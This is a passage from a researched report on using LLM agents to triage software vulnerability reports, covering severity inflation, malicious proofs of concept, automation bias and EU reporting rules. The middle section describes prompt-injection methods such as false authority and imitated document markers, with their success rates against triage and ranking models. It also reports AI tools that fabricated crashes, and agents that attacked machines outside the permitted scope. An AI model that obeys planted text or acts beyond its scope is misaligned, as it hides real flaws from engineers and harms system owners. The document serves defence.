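A report can mislead a model even when its author doesn't lie. Researchers earn larger rewards for more severe flaws, so they tend to describe the worst that a flaw could lead to. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight LLMs 240 reports from the bug bounty platform Huntr, where the researcher and the vendor had agreed on a CVSS rating for each. No model put more than half of the reports in the right severity category, and always answering Medium would have been right for 39%. With every prompt, every model rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

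One researcher showed that a site let users change an account's email address without entering the password. A frontier model inferred a complete account takeover, which the researcher had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. Feng and colleagues then rewrote the report to separate the researcher's claims from the observed effect, and the same model scored it 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, and for three of them the two published severity ratings disagreed, so the correct score was unsettled. The eight models in the main test are old, but the frontier model made the same kind of mistake. Elastic's engineers similarly found that early versions of their system adopted researchers' framing.

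Published proofs of concept are often useless rather than misleading. VulnCheck, a company whose staff review exploit code from GitHub, has accepted about 45% of new submissions this year, down from about 51% over the previous couple of years (VulnCheck, 2026). Most of the rejected repositories contain no exploit at all, and AI is increasing their number. React2Shell, a flaw in the web toolkit React, was disclosed on 3 December 2025, and almost all the first exploits were useless AI-generated code. Somebody published a working one the next afternoon. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits and blocked 127.

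Exploit code that doesn't work affects more than reproduction. One of the SSVC questions is whether attack code is public, and an agent that searched GitHub for the CVE number would have answered yes for React2Shell a day before any working code existed. The error would have done little harm because the flaw was so serious, but the same shortcut would raise the urgency of any flaw that attracts nonworking AI-generated code. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) also describes engineers spending hours on exploits that could never have worked, and writing detection rules from them that flag normal traffic and miss real attacks.

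### An answer about the wrong flaw

Agents can also introduce errors by retrieving the record for the wrong CVE. When researchers asked ChatGPT's web search about a CVE number that did not exist, it often returned records for CVEs from another year with the same final digits.

*LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025) tested what models do with such a record. The researchers chose 500 severe CVEs, 50 from each year from 2016 to 2025, and asked three open-weight models how an attacker could exploit each one. Each question identified the CVE only by its number. The researchers added the correct NVD description, a general definition of the term CVE, the description of another CVE with the same final digits, or nothing.

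One method for tracing the source of an answer sorts its words into three groups. A model represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector. If a word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors in the question, the method attributes the word to the question. If the sum also needs vectors from the retrieved text, the method attributes the word to that text. It attributes the remaining words to the model's own knowledge. The vectors come from the model's first layer, where they depend on little besides the word itself, so the method mainly measures how much of the supplied wording an answer reuses.

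The models relied on the wrong description about as much as on the right one, for old and new CVEs alike. For example, CVE-2024-5756 lets an attacker insert database commands through Email Subscribers, a WordPress plugin. Given the wrong description, Gemma 3 27B confidently described a missing check in a different plugin, Digital Publications. Given no description, it invented a flaw in VMware ESXi, a program for running virtual machines.

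The method measures reuse, not correctness, so it does not show what percentage of the answers were wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had little chance of detecting the switch because an NVD description usually leaves out its own CVE number. A newer model might recognise an older CVE, but it would have little chance with one published last week. The attribution score separated answers based on a useful description from answers based on generic text or none with 93 to 97% accuracy, but it did not distinguish answers based on the wrong CVE from good ones.

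The mistake gets harder to see as it passes from one agent to the next. Suppose one agent retrieves the Digital Publications text and summarizes it under the heading "CVE-2024-5756". The next agent looks for Digital Publications among a website's plugins, does not find it, and clears the alert, although the site runs a vulnerable version of Email Subscribers. The second agent did its job correctly, and the summary it received had the right CVE number.

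Ordinary code can prevent this error by retrieving records only by exact number and returning "not found" when there is no match. It can also store the number the database attaches to the record, instead of the number the agent requested, and compare the two before any model reads the text.

### Proofs of concept that attack the person running them

Some published exploits are built to harm whoever runs them. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) examined 20,433 GitHub repositories with proofs of concept for CVEs from 2016 to 2024, and judged about 2.5% of them, or roughly 510, likely to be malicious. At that rate, an automated pipeline that ran repositories at random would have about an even chance of running a malicious one by the 28th and a 92% chance by the 100th, and it could run that many quickly.

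In June 2026, a stranger suggested two proofs of concept to researchers at the bug bounty company YesWeHack. The researchers read the code before running it and noticed that one proof of concept needed an unfamiliar Python package. That package installed a second one, which contained malware. YesWeHack's *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security company Sekoia, identifies at least seven such malicious proofs of concept published since November 2025, all for well-known flaws. The malware stole saved passwords and files and let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

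An agent that read the repository before running it could easily have missed the malware, which was two packages away from the exploit. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file, didn't detect it either. The malware stayed inactive unless the expected exploit file had loaded it, so running the package alone in an isolated environment also failed to reveal it. A pipeline therefore needs to isolate every exploit it runs, including those that don't look suspicious.

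YesWeHack's researchers say they use strangers' code because every hour counts after a serious disclosure. This time pressure is growing. According to *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, attackers now exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch exists.

### Text written for the model

Prompt injection is text that someone puts in an agent's input to make the agent follow them instead of its operator. Elastic considers it the most likely attack on its triage system, because anyone can submit a report. An LLM receives the operator's instructions and the report as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that it will keep them apart. The hostile text can give the model an order, claim to come from someone in authority, or imitate the markers that separate documents so that the attacker's words seem to belong to the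 pipeline.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested these approaches on GPT-4o mini, an older model. In each test, they planted hostile text in 120 attack records, using fields that an attacker can fill in, such as a web address. Direct orders never got the model to label an attack harmless, but the other approaches often did.

| Defence | Labelling: false authority succeeded | Summarising: imitated markers succeeded |
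|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% |

Each percentage is uncertain by seven to nine points, so the keyword filter's apparent harm in the first column may be due to chance. The fixed set of answers restricted the model's output, but the attacker's claim was already in its input.

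Summaries are the greater worry for triage because analysts often read them instead of the evidence. With no defence, imitated markers caused the model to leave out or play down the attack in 96% of summaries. None of these summaries labelled the attack harmless outright, so a program that looked only for wrong labels would have missed them all.

Ranking is even easier to manipulate. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two documents better answered a search query, then planted an instruction in the one the model had not chosen. This reversed the choice in 99% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini and in every case with Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were often easier to steer. The attack's success rate rose from 16% with the smallest Gemma 3 model to 99% with the largest, perhaps because larger models are better at following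 instructions, including the attacker's. Flan-T5-XL, which has an older design, changed its choice in only 4% of cases.

The models then ranked 100 search results, with an instruction planted in every irrelevant one. The quality of Llama's top ten fell from 0.73 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.51 of the plain keyword search that had supplied the results. An outsider normally controls only a few reports in a triage queue and would do less damage, but may only want to get one report to the top.

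Scoring each report separately does not remove the problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on models that evaluate text, reports success rates of up to 73.8% against one small model and 89 to 99% in a study that refined the hostile text automatically. Changing the prompt template alone can shift a model's resistance by up to 40 percentage points, so a team can't estimate its own risk from other people's results.

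Stronger models resist crude attacks better in some tests, but careful attackers still succeed. In *Trusting the Tool*, Thornton found that hostile code comments had no significant effect on frontier models in 100 samples. Alexopoulos and colleagues kept refining misleading descriptions of code changes until they had hidden 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers in production use. Their cruder descriptions sometimes backfired by arousing suspicion.

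An attacker may be able to mislead the model without giving it any instructions. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's computer systems and had an LLM judge the security alerts. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also missed 31 to 44% of the attacks, so no alert about them reached an analyst. It missed more when the attacker wrote an innocent explanation into the logs. A filter that looks for instructions will not catch such an explanation because it contains none. These were alerts about network activity, not vulnerability reports, but a report that explains away a missing safety check could mislead a model in the same way.

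### Defences that work when the model is fooled

Telling a model to distrust its input gives little protection. In *Trusting the Tool*, no instruction reliably stopped models from accepting false assurances about code, and the most promising one failed when retested on new cases. Elastic assumes that any single defence can fail, and prepares for reports that try to change the verdict, steal credentials, gradually shift what the system accepts, break out of the test environment, install malicious packages or waste computing power. Its defences are listed below, roughly from strongest to weakest.

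The most important rule is that the agent cannot act outside the pipeline. It only writes its analysis to storage, so a manipulated agent cannot approve a bounty payment. Separate software uses the stored analysis to post the comment that engineers act on. The rule matters most for agents with wider powers. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) describes experiments in which hostile reports led automated repair agents to make harmful changes to code. Czarniak therefore advises letting agents propose code changes but requiring a person to approve them.

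Elastic's rule has one exception. A recommendation to reproduce a flaw starts a test machine without anyone approving it. If a hostile report misleads the analysing agent, the steps in that report can be run, and the remaining defences have to contain them.

Another defense is to limit the agent's credentials, since it can't leak a password it doesn't have. Elastic says that the key to its HackerOne account stays with the software that runs the workflow, but another passage in the same post describes the analysis machine as having access to it. The analysis machine also has to fetch the report from an index of all reports. If its key can read the whole index, a manipulated agent could reach descriptions of flaws that Elastic has not fixed yet. Czarniak recommends short-lived keys that work for only one branch of one code repository. A key that opens a single report would follow the same principle.

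Analysis and reproduction also run on separate machines, and each shuts down within 30 minutes. The reproduction machine has no access to the collection of past reports. It runs the researcher's steps in a container with 512 megabytes of memory and a five-minute limit. Elastic uses whole virtual machines because containers on one host share its operating system kernel, and an attack might break out through that kernel. Discarding the machine would also have removed the malware that YesWeHack found, which installed itself so that it would run again with later Python programs.

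Network filtering stops stolen data from leaving and further malware from arriving. The container that runs the researcher's steps has no internet access, and all other traffic goes through a single proxy. The malware in YesWeHack's case received its commands through Mapbox, a legitimate mapping service. A short list of permitted addresses would have blocked this traffic, but a filter that blocks known bad addresses would have let it through.

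An exploit that has to download a package will fail in an isolated container even if the flaw is real. Czarniak advises discarding an AI-generated finding when its test fails in the sandbox, which saves engineers' time but would also discard real flaws like this one.

The reviewer agent is the weakest defence because it reads the same hostile report as the agent it checks. Elastic's reviewer can catch a manipulated analysis, but both agents are Claude, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested LLMs as screeners of hostile issue reports, and even the best model struggled despite detailed guidance on warning signs. Reports designed to introduce denial-of-service flaws were the hardest to spot because they resembled ordinary requests to validate input.

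A reviewer does better when it checks individual claims. In *Trusting the Tool*, a model compared each of a tool's claims with the code in a separate call, and the model making the final decision then saw the refuted claims. On 300 new pairs of functions, accuracy rose by 12 points when the tool gave false assurances and did not fall when the tool was right. The gain was about half as large for a second model and could have been due to chance. This suggests giving the reviewer of a vulnerability report a list of its claims and the source code, but not the researcher's prose.

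Attackers could also try to influence later decisions. Elastic builds its rules into the machine image and keeps nothing between runs, so one report cannot change how the system treats the next. But the company plans to feed engineers' decisions back into the system, and an outsider who got several bad reports accepted could then shift its standards. The prompt already includes outsiders' past reports as worked examples.

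### The person who reads the verdict

Even if all these barriers hold, the agent can still give an engineer a wrong answer. Elastic's engineers receive a manipulated analysis in the same format as a sound one. An inflated verdict wastes an engineer's time and may lead to an undeserved bounty, but a wrong dismissal can leave a real flaw unfixed.

People also rely too much on other automated aids. *Trusting the Tool* describes a systematic review of software that advises doctors, which found that wrong advice led doctors into errors. It also describes research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite specific evidence whenever it judges a vulnerability harmless, and showing the reader where each piece of evidence came from. An engineer could then see when the only evidence for that verdict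 was a sentence in the report itself.

A pipeline can also limit which cases the model may close. In Canale's full system, ordinary code sends the highest-risk alerts to analysts without using the model. About 80% of the attacks that the system detected reached people this way. A vulnerability pipeline could similarly send analysts every flaw listed in KEV and every severe flaw on an exposed machine, since an outsider's report can't change whether a flaw meets either condition.

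The model judged the other 25 attacks in Canale's first three simulations and none got past it, but four did in three further simulations. An attacker who adapted the cover story to the system also failed in all seven attempts, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%.

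## What is left to human judgement

Nearly every system described so far hands its result to a person, and several of those people have written this year about how they spend their time. The most detailed accounts come from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. Its library, libcurl, has an estimated thirty billion installations.

### Real bugs with the wrong label

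In 2025, curl's problem was reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one where the faulty function did not exist and the AI had made up the crash. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Copilot or Culprit?*, and curl ended its bug bounty programme early in 2026. By April the share had recovered to around 16%. The number of reports kept growing, and in May Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg's count of more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

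Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that invented reports have practically disappeared at curl since the spring. A November scan by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, gives an idea of what replaced them. The service sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities, 44 of them LOW and one MEDIUM, and the curl team assessed them all.

| Curl team's verdict | Findings |
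|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity LOW | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The wrong way round: the suggested fix would have created the flaw | 1 |

Other batches also included many findings that were not treated as vulnerabilities. A security engineer from the company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code and found 22 issues. The team was treating one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reported the result. About 43% of ordinary reports earlier in the year described a bug that was not a vulnerability.

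Reproducing these findings does little to separate vulnerabilities from other problems. Stenberg finds that AI-written reports now often come with good reproducers (code that triggers the problem), and 41 of the 45 findings described a real problem. A pipeline that reproduced all 41 and passed them on as vulnerabilities would have a precision of 12%. A person must still decide whether each problem matters for security, and Stenberg estimates that assessing each report takes hours to days. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

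The curl team's threshold for what counts as a vulnerability also changes. Curl had recently raised its requirements for a LOW severity rating, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* described confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then withdrawing the verdict. A triage system tuned on curl's decisions from April would match the team's decisions less well in November, even if the system had not got worse.

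### Why the queues break

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, used to tell new colleagues that vulnerability reports deserve special treatment because the reporter offered a rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither the insight nor the secrecy is worth much now. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models, so the scarce work is checking which findings are real. Outsiders whom the maintainers have no reason to trust can't help with that, because somebody has to check their assessment too.

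Stenberg is partly taking the opposite approach. Since 26 October, curl has handled LOW and MEDIUM reports in public, so that anyone can comment on them or propose a fix. He admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes to spread the work over more people. Both positions can hold, because a maintainer can run a stranger's patch or test but learns little from a stranger's opinion that a flaw is harmless.

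Casey Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, traces the trouble to their basic design. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, explains that Bugcrowd wanted to almost never throw out a real vulnerability, so a skilled person reviewed every plausible report. Obvious junk is quick to close, but a plausible report that turns out to be nothing takes about an hour. The design worked while such reports were rare.

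Ellis reports figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. The queue now receives around 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. Proving that a reported problem doesn't exist takes an engineer at least an hour, so these empty reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of about 15 people. Even if all 1,000 of the earlier monthly submissions had been empty, they would have taken less than half as long.

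GNOME developer Michael Catanzaro says most AI-generated reports are now good. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), he still complains of exaggerated severity and calls fabricated crash traces "not uncommon". Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many reporters lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

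### How far the accounts can be trusted

Stenberg, Valsorda, Ellis and Catanzaro write about vulnerability reports because the reports are a problem for them, and maintainers without this problem have less reason to write. These four also base their counts on their own verdicts, so the counts would not show it if curl's team had wrongly dismissed some of the 36 bugs.

Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that close to a third of incoming code changes were low quality or AI-generated in projects with more than 50 contributors, compared with about a quarter across projects of all sizes. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top worry, and three in four maintainers use AI to help vet incoming changes.

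The survey answers are people's guesses about their own queues, and the question groups poor work with good AI-written work. The question is also about code changes, whereas at curl, according to Stenberg's talk, the surge has affected only vulnerability reports, not ordinary issues or code changes. The survey is decent evidence that maintainers feel overloaded, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerability reports are wrong.

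Liu and colleagues used LLMs, with people resolving disagreements, to classify 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They found AI involvement in 3,000 reports, and in 396 of those an AI had discovered the bug. Maintainers had judged 101 of the 396 valid and 48 invalid, and had not decided on the other 247. The large number of undecided reports is consistent with maintainers' complaint that assessment is the bottleneck.

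The completeness of a report was a poor guide to whether it was valid. Half of the AI-involved reports contained high-quality information, compared with a third of the others, but within the same project and quarter, maintainers confirmed no larger share of them. The odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high when reporters had used AI to reproduce the bug, which would raise a 50% chance to 69%. Using AI to write the report made no significant difference. Maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5% of others, though the sample was small.

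The data leave out private reports, which most projects prefer for serious vulnerabilities. They also leave out any AI use that nobody mentioned or suspected.

Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs of their own, after checking each one and staying available for questions. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. That is a much higher share than 101 out of 396. It suggests that outsiders can take over some of the checking if they do it before submitting. But the researchers picked the bugs and the projects, and the maintainers still had to read all 53 reports.

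### Analysts who see a machine's verdict

If a person makes the final decision, it matters how they respond to an answer an agent has already given. Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's answer automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to stop using the tool.

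No published experiment seems to have compared how professional analysts triage vulnerability reports with and without an agent's verdict. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) are studying how people patch flaws with an LLM, but they have run only a pilot. The closest good experiment is about phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked alone. A second saw a Microsoft agent's verdicts and reasoning, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono attached a false verdict and a plausible reason to one malicious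 and one harmless email in each queue.

Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as those without it, if they read only the emails it flagged and it made no errors. With an error-prone agent and more attacks in the queue, they found 3.1 times as many. Most of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent had not flagged. The analysts did not simply approve the agent's alarms, but when it wrongly cleared a malicious email, those who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts judging the same kind of email alone.

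Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. The published rates can be used to check this. If 200 of 1,000 emails are attacks and an agent flags 200 emails, 160 of them correctly, it clears the other 800, including 40 attacks.

| Arrangement | Emails that analysts read | Attacks found, of 200 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
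| Analysts alone | 1,000 | 164 | 285 |
| Analysts read only what the agent flags | 200 | 141 | 22 |
| Analysts read everything and see the agent's verdicts | 1,000 | 162 | 128 |

Reading the 800 cleared emails finds about 22 of the 40 missed attacks. At about 1.8 minutes per email, this takes 24 hours, or just over an hour per attack found. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) Many companies would accept that. With a more accurate agent or fewer attacks, each missed attack would take longer to find, and Bono's advice would look better.

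The bias could be stronger or weaker for vulnerability reports than for phishing. Reports take far longer to assess, which makes deferring more tempting, but engineers know their own product. Bono also told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so their trust was partly reasonable. If the engineers at Elastic, who decide every report themselves, reacted as these analysts did, they would overlook nearly half of the real flaws that the system wrongly rejects.

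Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and varied whether the final recommendation was attributed to a human expert or an AI. Students disagreed with the recommendation more often when they thought an AI had written it. Those who knew more about security tended to agree with the recommendations more. The researchers call the study a plausibility probe, and it measured the effect of the attribution, not whether the students were right to disagree.

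The two results are compatible because the students knew nothing about the AI's record, while Bono's analysts could see an accuracy figure. Expertise and a stake in the outcome may also matter. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which LLM help improved routine security decisions but increased automation bias among participants less able to keep their own judgement.

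Showing the agent's reasons doesn't necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. For a vulnerability report, a file name and line number would be easier to check than three paragraphs on why no attacker could reach the code.

Automation bias also undermines the figures companies collect from live systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, and notes that the analysts' verdicts could not serve as an independent test because the assistant's reasoning had influenced them. Any agreement rate has the same problem if engineers read the system's comment before deciding.

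Human control can also weaken in tasks other than judging a verdict. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, spend eight hours on identical networks. The half who could use an LLM agent produced more valid findings and got into more machines than the others, but they also attacked far more machines outside the permitted scope. The same agent working alone never got a foothold on an internal machine, so the testers added a lot, but they did not reliably keep the attacks within scope.

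### Facts, values, policy and accountability

Some triage decisions are left to people only because nobody has written down a fact needed to make them, while others would remain with people however good the data and models became.

| Reason | Example | Would better data settle it? | Would a better model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Does a firewall already block this attack? | Yes | Only by finding the data faster |
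| Values | How many real flaws may a team lose to save a week of work? | No, but it shows the price | No |
| Policy | Does the project promise safety for absurd combinations of options? | Yes, where a written rule covers the case | It would apply the rules more reliably |
| Accountability | Who notifies the authorities, and answers for a late notice? | No | No, but it can draft the notice |

Missing facts are the easiest problem to address. They include a system's value to its owner, which the SSVC study had to invent, and compensating controls, which are protections elsewhere that block an attack. Stenberg (2026) describes a large US power infrastructure company whose scanner flagged an old libcurl.dll in a Windows system folder. The company asked the curl project to upgrade the file. The project couldn't, because thousands of Windows programs install their own copy, and only the people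 who built that copy can safely replace it. The company needed to find out which program had installed the file. An agent with access to the machine could look for that program, but without access even the best model could only explain why it couldn't identify it.

Values enter when somebody has to choose between two kinds of mistake. Suppose an agent recommends rejecting a report. Let p be the probability that the flaw is nevertheless real, q the probability that a reviewer would notice, L the loss from leaving the flaw unfixed and c the cost of the review. Reviewing is worth it if

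p × q × L > c.

Data can supply p, q and c. Suppose an hour's review costs $100 and 9% of rejections are real flaws, as estimated earlier for Elastic. If the reviewer catches 83% of them, as Bono's unaided analysts did, reviewing pays off when the average missed flaw costs more than about $1,300. If the agent's verdict lowers the catch rate to 54%, the threshold rises to about $2,100. The company still has to estimate L, which is difficult because most missed flaws cost nothing and a few could ruin it or hurt its customers. Its managers must decide how heavily to weigh those rare cases. Bono made a similar choice in awarding analysts four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email.

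A project's policy determines what counts as a vulnerability. AI models now find strange sequences of libcurl options that make it misbehave, and Stenberg would like to refuse more of these because no real application uses them. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists examples of problems the project doesn't consider vulnerabilities. Once someone has written such a rule, an AI system can apply it. *Not a Security Issue* describes a scan of curl in which the AI scanner read the policy and dropped findings such as a small memory leak. The scan produced less noise than scans of comparable projects without a written policy.

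Better models would follow such rules more consistently and could point out where the rules conflict. But they could not decide what the project should promise its users, a question that new kinds of report keep raising. The project is not entirely free to choose either. Stenberg considered dismissing all LOW-severity reports, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, so if curl refused to assign a number to a real vulnerability, somebody else would.

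Some decisions need a person or organisation to answer for them. curl handles lesser flaws in public, which gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, and Stenberg openly accepts this so that the team can keep going. People may also dispute who deserves credit when several of them run the same tools and report the same flaw within days. An agent can compare timestamps and prepare an announcement, but if curl's users or reporters feel wronged, they will want an explanation from somebody who can change the decision.

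### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software on the EU market to report severe security incidents, as well as flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the Act does not take effect until December 2027. Reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also applies to open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

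The manufacturer has three deadlines:

- 24 hours after becoming aware of the exploitation, for a first notice
- 72 hours after becoming aware, for a fuller notification
- 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available, for a final report

Doc McConnell, policy head at the product security company Finite State, says in The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026) that filling in the forms is easy compared with finding out within hours whether the flaw is in the company's products and whether attackers are using it. Many companies lack an accurate software inventory. Finite State sells help with this, but the point fits the evidence on missing facts. Agents can help by matching a new KEV entry against every product's SBOM in minutes, including at night and at weekends.

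Deciding whether the duty applies is harder to delegate. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one with "reliable evidence" that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). Suppose a customer's log shows a suspicious request. An agent can collect similar logs and estimate the probability of an attack, but somebody has to decide whether 60% amounts to reliable evidence. Or suppose the KEV entry concerns a library that the product contains but never calls. Better data could confirm this, but lawyers would still have to decide whether the company must report the vulnerability.

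Triage agents may make it less clear when a reporting deadline starts. If an agent reads a customer's message at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and records a probable attack, but no engineer sees the record until Monday, the manufacturer may have trouble arguing that it became aware only on Monday. A manufacturer that uses a triage agent therefore also needs someone on call to act on its findings.

Volunteers have more freedom. Curl took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, although it is a CVE Numbering Authority and the rules require it to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg judged that the body above curl in the CVE programme could assign CVE numbers in an emergency, which it never had to do.

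### Letting agents close reports alone

There is a reasonable case for letting an agent close some reports without a person, because reports that nobody has time to read are effectively rejected without a reason. In Liu and colleagues' data, 62% of the AI-discovered reports had no verdict. Stenberg's talk includes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of triage on each would cost $128,000. Few companies will spend that, so without an agent most of those findings would get no verdict.

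Choosing which reports to automate matters more than choosing the model. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Cyber Risk Triage*, Norris, Bhatt and Wu (2026) found that automated recommendations based on the likelihood of exploitation became unstable when that likelihood was in the middle of the range. They propose automating the clear cases and sending the middle ones to analysts. In vulnerability reports, a clear case might be an exact duplicate or a claim about a function that doesn't exist.

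Reports that claim only a low severity are another candidate for closing by an agent. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. None of the OSS Scanner's 45 findings turned out worse than its label, and the one MEDIUM became a LOW. If that holds elsewhere, the claimed severity is an upper limit, and wrongly closing a LOW report does little harm. The pattern would hold less well once researchers learned that an agent closes every LOW, because they could claim MEDIUM instead. Manipulation is less of a worry for closures than for acceptances, since people who submit a report rarely want it closed.

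Agents should also keep the findings they close. Discarding all 45 findings would have lost five vulnerabilities and 36 bugs worth fixing. Curl moves such bugs to its ordinary issue list and reopens a verdict if anyone makes a convincing argument. An agent could do the same and state its reason for closing a finding, which would partly answer Ellis's objection that good researchers learn not to bother with the queue after a wrong dismissal.

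Somebody must still check the reports the agent closes, which is easier for large organisations than for small projects. If engineers review 300 randomly chosen closures without seeing the agent's reasons and find no real flaw, the true share of mistakes is probably below 1% (the upper 95% limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). At an hour each, the review takes 300 hours, which is at most an eighth of the time Microsoft spends on empty reports each month (at least 2,400 hours). A project the size of curl, which receives somewhat more than one report a day, would need to review most of a year's reports to reach the same certainty.

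Even if the system passed such an audit, Microsoft would still have to decide whether the remaining errors were acceptable. At an error rate of 1% on 2,400 closures, it could still wrongly close up to 24 real flaws a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on which products contain the flaws and what else the engineers would do with 2,400 hours.
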